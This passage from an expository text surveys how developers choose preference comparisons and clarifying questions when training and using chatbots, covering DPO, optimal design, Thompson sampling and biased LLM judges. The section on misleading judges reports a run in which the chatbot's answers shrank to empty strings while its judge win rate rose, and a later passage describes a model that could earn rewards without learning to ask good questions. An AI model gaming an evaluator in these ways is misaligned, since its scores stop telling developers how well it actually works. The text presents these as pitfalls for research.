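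Zhou and Biyik also trained agents with the learned reward functions. The agents performed about equally well whichever of the five methods had chosen the questions. They did as well as agents trained with the true reward, or slightly worse. On these tasks, predicting a person's preferences more accurately did not lead to noticeably better behaviour.

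## Choosing questions for training and using language models

Developers train chatbots on comparisons. A person, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two answers from a language model and picks the better one. Training can take tens of thousands of these comparisons, so it matters which pairs the annotators see. Once the chatbot is in use, it also has to decide what to ask the user before acting on an unclear request.

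### How comparisons train a chatbot

In the older method, developers first train a reward model, which estimates the annotators' utility function. They take a language model, replace its output layer with one that gives each answer a single number, and train it so that these numbers predict the labels under the logistic response model. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers with high estimated utility, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

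Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. For each labelled pair, let A be the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the chatbot's probability of writing the preferred answer, and let B be the same for the rejected answer. DPO treats

1 / (1 + exp(−b(A − B)))

as the probability of the annotator's choice, and adjusts the chatbot to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The constant b controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. Before training, A and B are zero for every pair, so the formula gives every choice a probability of one half, even if one answer is obviously better. A label that anyone could have predicted can therefore still change the chatbot.

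### Optimal design

Optimal design is a branch of statistics that plans experiments to make estimates as precise as possible. Suppose an answer's utility is a weighted sum of its features, and let d be the list of differences between the features of two answers. If the annotator picks the first answer with probability p, the Fisher information matrix of the comparison is

p(1 − p) d dᵀ

The entry in row i and column j is p(1 − p)dᵢdⱼ. The matrix measures how precisely the choice would determine the weights near their current estimate. The sum of the matrices for all the comparisons is M, and its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights.

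The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer, but two nearly identical answers have almost the same features, so comparing them gives little information. With a single feature of weight 1, the information is 0.0025 at d = 0.1, where annotators choose almost at random. It peaks at 0.44 when d is about 2.4, where the annotator picks the better answer 92% of the time, and falls to 0.09 at d = 6, where the choice is almost certain.

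D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximise the determinant of M, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. G-optimal design minimises the variance of the least certain utility difference, which is the largest value of dᵀM⁻¹d over all the pairs. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, each comparison varies one of them by 1, and the two options in each comparison are about equally likely to be chosen. Five comparisons on each feature give a determinant of 1.56 and a largest variance of 0.8. Nine on accuracy and one on brevity give a determinant of 0.56 and a largest variance of 4, so the even split is better by both criteria.

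If the belief about the weights is approximately normal, its entropy falls by half the increase in log₂ of the determinant. The comparisons that D-optimal design chooses, those with the largest determinant, therefore also give the largest information gain about the weights.

Language models have far more than two features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small model. Each comparison measures only one combination of features, so with fewer than 4,096 comparisons some combinations remain unmeasured and the determinant is zero. Programs avoid this by adding a starting belief about the weights.

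### Pairs that are already settled

Both criteria measure how uncertain a utility difference is, but not whether its sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that this wastes labels if the aim is to predict which answer in each pair is better. Suppose the estimated difference is 3, plus or minus 2, for one pair and 0.2, plus or minus 0.8, for another. A rule based only on interval width selects the first pair, although it is already clear which answer in that pair is better.

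Zhao and Jun's greedy rule scores each pair by subtracting the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the next question is about the second. Pairs whose sign is settled have negative scores and receive no more questions while any other pair is unsettled.

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal rule. Suppose there are n pairs, each depending on a separate weight, and the utilities differ by 1 in every pair except the last, where they differ by a small amount ε. A G-optimal rule divides the questions almost evenly among the pairs, so getting enough labels for the last pair takes on the order of n/ε² labels in total. The greedy rule needs on the order of n + 1/ε². With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels for the G-optimal rule and 200 for the greedy rule, ignoring constants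 and logarithmic factors.

Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm whose guarantee depends on the difficulty of the particular problem. For a given division of the labels among the pairs, they measure how hard a pair is to settle by the variance of its estimated difference divided by the square of its true difference. The hardest pair has the largest ratio, and ρ is the value of that largest ratio under the division that makes it smallest. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to ρ, apart from logarithmic factors. If the utilities in a pair never differ by more than 2, every method that settles all the pairs with probability 1 − δ needs at least 0.84 ρ ln(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, so this term is close to the best possible. Earlier guarantees for selecting preference data covered only the worst case, so they were the same for easy and hard problems.

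The other terms are still too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice. With 15 features, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the formula for the warm-up stage gives about 5 million labels, whereas the version that Zhao and Jun tested used 75. The full algorithm must also repeat all its main questions at the end, because its confidence bound does not cover questions chosen in response to earlier answers.

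Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They kept a small language model fixed and fitted only the weights on its features, 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design started well but stopped improving. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

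They then used the fitted weights to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the greedy rule's picks higher on average than those of each other rule. Its advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

### Disagreement and Thompson sampling

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a model of uncertainty instead of a design criterion. Their chatbot, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the annotator's choice for every pair of answers, and the annotator then compared the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues had used the same rule for robots and games. An ensemble of 100 is practical because the networks all share one large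 language model and together add less than 5% to its size.

The task in one prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The rule selected the answers "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between them would reveal almost nothing about what annotators value.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this chatbot did as well as one trained conventionally on 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction came from updating the chatbot after every 64 labels, so that later questions were about better answers. The conventional method collects all its labels on answers from the original chatbot. A version that updated just as often but asked about random pairs also did much better than the conventional method. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but they got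 this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond their data.

Dueling Thompson sampling, which González and colleagues developed for Bayesian optimisation, needs a probability distribution from which to draw utility functions. A Gaussian process can provide one, but it becomes impractical with many variables or many comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a neural network instead. After ordinary training, the program fits a normal distribution to the roughly 512 weights of the last layer using the Laplace approximation, which is based on the curvature of the training loss around the best estimate. The more steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best estimate, the more precisely the data determine that weight.

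The program uses this distribution to pick the first answer by Thompson sampling. It picks the rival using a mixture of two scores. One favours other strong answers, and the other, as in the original rule, favours answers whose chance of winning is most uncertain. Cercola and colleagues tested five mixtures on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model in place of the annotator. After 1,400 labels, training on pairs chosen by the best mixture gave correct predictions for 59.7% of new choices, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. All five mixtures beat random selection on average over three runs.

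With 3,500 labels the gap was wider, at 63.5% against 54.9%, but this was a single run. Random selection scored lower than it had with 1,400 labels, which suggests that chance played a part. The experiment also measured only how well the reward model predicted choices, not whether a chatbot trained with that model would write better answers.

### Two larger tests against random pairs

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random pairs with one active rule in DPO, at equal numbers of labels. Their chatbots had between about 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The active rule first picked the prompts to which the chatbot's answers were least predictable. From these it took the pairs with the largest difference in the utilities that DPO implies. Other models supplied the labels and judged how often the trained chatbot's answers beat those of the original. Some of the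 win rates were as follows:

| Task | Judge | Chatbot | Random pairs | Active rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% |

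Random pairs had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and chatbot, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. Each average covers three runs, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

The last row shows where the active rule helped most. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and the chatbot's score on standard tests of general ability fell by 9.6 percentage points on average, while with the active rule it did not fall. But the active rule did not reliably prevent such losses. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, two of the three chatbots lost more than 9 points on average with the active rule too.

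Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found more support for active selection, though not for the standard rules. They generated answers to about 60,000 prompts with 30 language models from 12 families, and built a set of labelled pairs with each of nine selection rules. They then trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each set, once as a chatbot with DPO and once as a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model for seven of the rules, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chatbot score averages four tests, and the researchers treat differences below 0.008 for chatbots and 0.02 for reward models as noise.

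| Rule | Pair it selects | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A likely winner and a likely loser | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference | +0.120 | +0.339 |
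| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | One answer from a large model and one from a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling is good at finding the best answers, as its theory predicts. But it compares two strong answers, and the chatbot learns little from the small difference between them. The rules designed to find pairs with a large difference did far better. A chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

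DeltaQwen, the best rule for the chatbot, needs no labels. It pairs answers from two models of the same family, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. The expected information gain from asking an annotator about such a pair is close to zero, because the annotator's choice is so predictable. The pair is still useful to DPO, which starts by treating both answers in any pair as equally likely to be preferred and needs clear examples of good and bad answers.

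DeltaQwen came last when the pairs were used to train a reward model, which has to score answers of many kinds, while random pairs did fairly well. The ranking also depended on the training method. With two alternatives to DPO, DeltaQwen fell behind, and both random pairs and double Thompson sampling performed well once there was enough data. The rules that select pairs with large differences were among the best throughout.

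### Why the results differ

These studies had different goals. Zhao and Jun wanted to predict the better answer in every pair, and the labels that remained useful were those for close calls. Melikidze and colleagues wanted a better chatbot, which improved little from training on close calls. A rule that is nearly optimal for learning the utility function can therefore do worse than random selection at improving the chatbot. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the chatbot trained with it.

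The available answers matter too. The second step of Oh and colleagues' active rule also favoured pairs with large differences, but every answer came from the chatbot being trained, and the rule used that chatbot's own implied utilities to measure the differences. Answers from thirty models of very different sizes differ much more. Oh and colleagues suggest that when all the answers come from the current chatbot, they are already so relevant that a random pair teaches it nearly as much as a selected one.

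They also suggest that modern language models need only slight adjustment after their initial training, which leaves little for selection to improve. The results of Cercola and colleagues fit this explanation, since their model was about a hundredth the size of Qwen2.5-7B and predicted choices only a little better than chance. But nobody has run the same rule on models ranging from very small to very large, and Oh and colleagues tested none above 7 billion parameters.

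The rules also measure different kinds of uncertainty. The first step of Oh and colleagues' rule measures how unpredictable the chatbot's wording is. A request for a poem has countless possible answers, even when the program can confidently predict which ones annotators will like. The rule has no probability distribution over utility functions, so its failure is weak evidence against information gain. The other studies represent uncertainty about utility, but mainly in the last layers of the network. If the features those layers receive leave out something that annotators care about, all the members of an ensemble may make the same wrong prediction. Asghari and colleagues list uncertainty in the deeper layers as future work.

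Judges can also mislead. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs with the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The win rate had still risen above 70%, so this run would look like a success if selection rules were compared by win rate alone.

Selecting questions also takes time and computation. One round of selecting, labelling and training took Oh and colleagues 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues generated 30 answers to each prompt and used only two. The extra computation makes little sense when another model supplies the labels cheaply. It could be worthwhile if each label takes a doctor ten minutes, but none of these chatbot experiments used newly collected human labels.

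### Choosing who answers

Some methods that Liu and colleagues review give each annotator their own value of g and choose the annotator along with the comparison. For annotator j, the Fisher information becomes

gⱼ² p(1 − p) d dᵀ

and the program can apply a criterion such as D-optimal design to all combinations of comparison and annotator.

A less reliable annotator can provide more information when two answers differ greatly in utility. If the utilities are nearly equal, an annotator with g = 2 provides four times as much information as one with g = 1. If they differ by 4, the annotator with g = 1 provides 13 times as much as the one with g = 2. The more reliable annotator almost never picks the worse answer, so the choice shows only that the difference is large. The less reliable annotator's occasional mistakes help to show how large it is. This advantage depends on the program knowing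 both values of g and on the logistic model being right. A program that only needs to know which answer is better gains little from a pair with such different utilities, whoever labels it.

A single g per person may also be too simple, since someone can be reliable about medicine and careless about poetry. Some newer methods let g vary with the topic. It is also unclear whose preferences the chatbot should follow. If annotators have different values and the program treats disagreement with the majority as unreliability, it will stop consulting people with unusual views.

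A language model can serve as a cheap annotator, but it has biases, such as a preference for a certain style. Developers can correct for these by calibrating its labels against human labels, but *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this may not be enough. Biases that cancel out over an ordinary sample of comparisons may not cancel out over the pairs that active selection chooses.

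Their method gives the judge its own weights. The judge's log-odds of picking the first answer are the human log-odds plus a weighted sum of features that might bias it, and the program estimates both sets of weights from human and judge labels together. When it selects pairs, it counts only information that it can attribute to human preferences. With one feature of each kind, this is

A − C²/D

where A is the information about the human weight, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. Suppose people value thoroughness and the judge is biased towards length. If the more thorough answer is also longer by the same amount in every selected pair, C² = AD and the judge's labels provide no usable information, because either motive would explain them. If it is longer in half the pairs and shorter by the same amount in the other half, C is zero for close calls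 and nothing is lost.

The method also gives more weight to errors that would change the chatbot's behaviour. Du and colleagues tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena with 17 judges. Its average regret was 29.1% lower than that of an otherwise identical design that ignored the overlap. They also found that the method can do worse than that design if the program has learned a poor description of the judge's biases.

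### Questions that a model writes itself

In use, a language model can ask about anything that it can put into words. This gives it far more possible questions than a program that compares items from a catalogue, but it has no ready-made list of hypotheses or table of predicted answers. *BED-LLM* (2025) and several later studies combine language models with Bayesian experimental design, the general theory of choosing experiments by their expected information. The usual procedure has four steps:

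1. The model writes a sample of hypotheses about what the user wants, consistent with the conversation so far.
2. It writes several possible questions.
3. For each question, it predicts the answer under each hypothesis.
4. The program asks the question with the highest expected information gain, gives more weight to the hypotheses that fit the answer, and repeats the process or acts.

Suppose a user writes "tidy up my photos". The model samples eight hypotheses. In four the user wants to delete duplicates, in two to sort the photos by date, and in two to shrink large files. The right job is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, except that deleting photos against the user's wishes is worth −4. With no question, the best choice is to sort or to shrink, each worth 0.25. If users answer correctly, three possible questions compare as follows:

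| Question | Information gain | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I delete any photos?" | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| "Should I sort them by date?" | 0.811 bits | 0.25 |
| "Should I delete, sort or shrink?" | 1.5 bits | 0.75 |

Asking about deletion gives only slightly more information than asking about sorting, but it is worth twice as much because the answer settles whether the risky job is safe.

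A chatbot could instead show the user the best pair of finished results and ask which is better. If users choose without mistakes, the theorem about recommendation sets implies that this question is worth at least as much as any yes-or-no question, although it takes more effort to answer.

Predicting the answers is the hard part. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) does it with computer code in a version of the game Battleship, in which a player can fire at a hidden tile or ask a yes-or-no question about the board. The program translates each question into a function that returns the correct answer for any board. It assumes that the reply it receives is wrong with probability ε, either because the other player slipped or because the translation was faulty. This is the constant-error response model. If the boards on which the correct answer is yes have a total probability p, the information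 gain is

h(p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε) − h(ε)

where h is the entropy of a two-way answer.

Most everyday questions are harder to express in code, so for the shopping assistant in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), the program uses a language model to estimate how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis. The assistant asked more informative questions than the methods it was compared with and was more likely to find the customer's preferred product. *CA-BED* (2026) also uses a language model to estimate these probabilities, and plans over several turns of the conversation.

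All these methods depend on the model's own guesses. If no imagined user in its sample wants what the real user wants, the questions will only distinguish between wrong hypotheses. Overconfidence can also make the model, like any learner that uses information gain, skip useful questions.

The procedure is also slow, because the model has to make many predictions before each question. Some researchers therefore train a model to write good questions directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. A simulated user supplies the replies during training. It has to answer only what the model asked, because the reward depends on both the question and the reply. If the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any vague question, the model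 earns high rewards without learning to ask good ones.

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a language model instead learns to imitate a separate Bayesian program that chooses questions to maximise expected information gain. Developers do the computationally intensive calculation once, during training, and can check the program's beliefs, which is difficult when a language model estimates its own information gain. Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions could apply what they learned to new kinds of recommendation and shopping tasks. The skill learned by the 2026 model did not transfer in the same way to tasks left out of training. The earlier models only had to interpret the information they received, whereas the newer one also had to choose what to ask.
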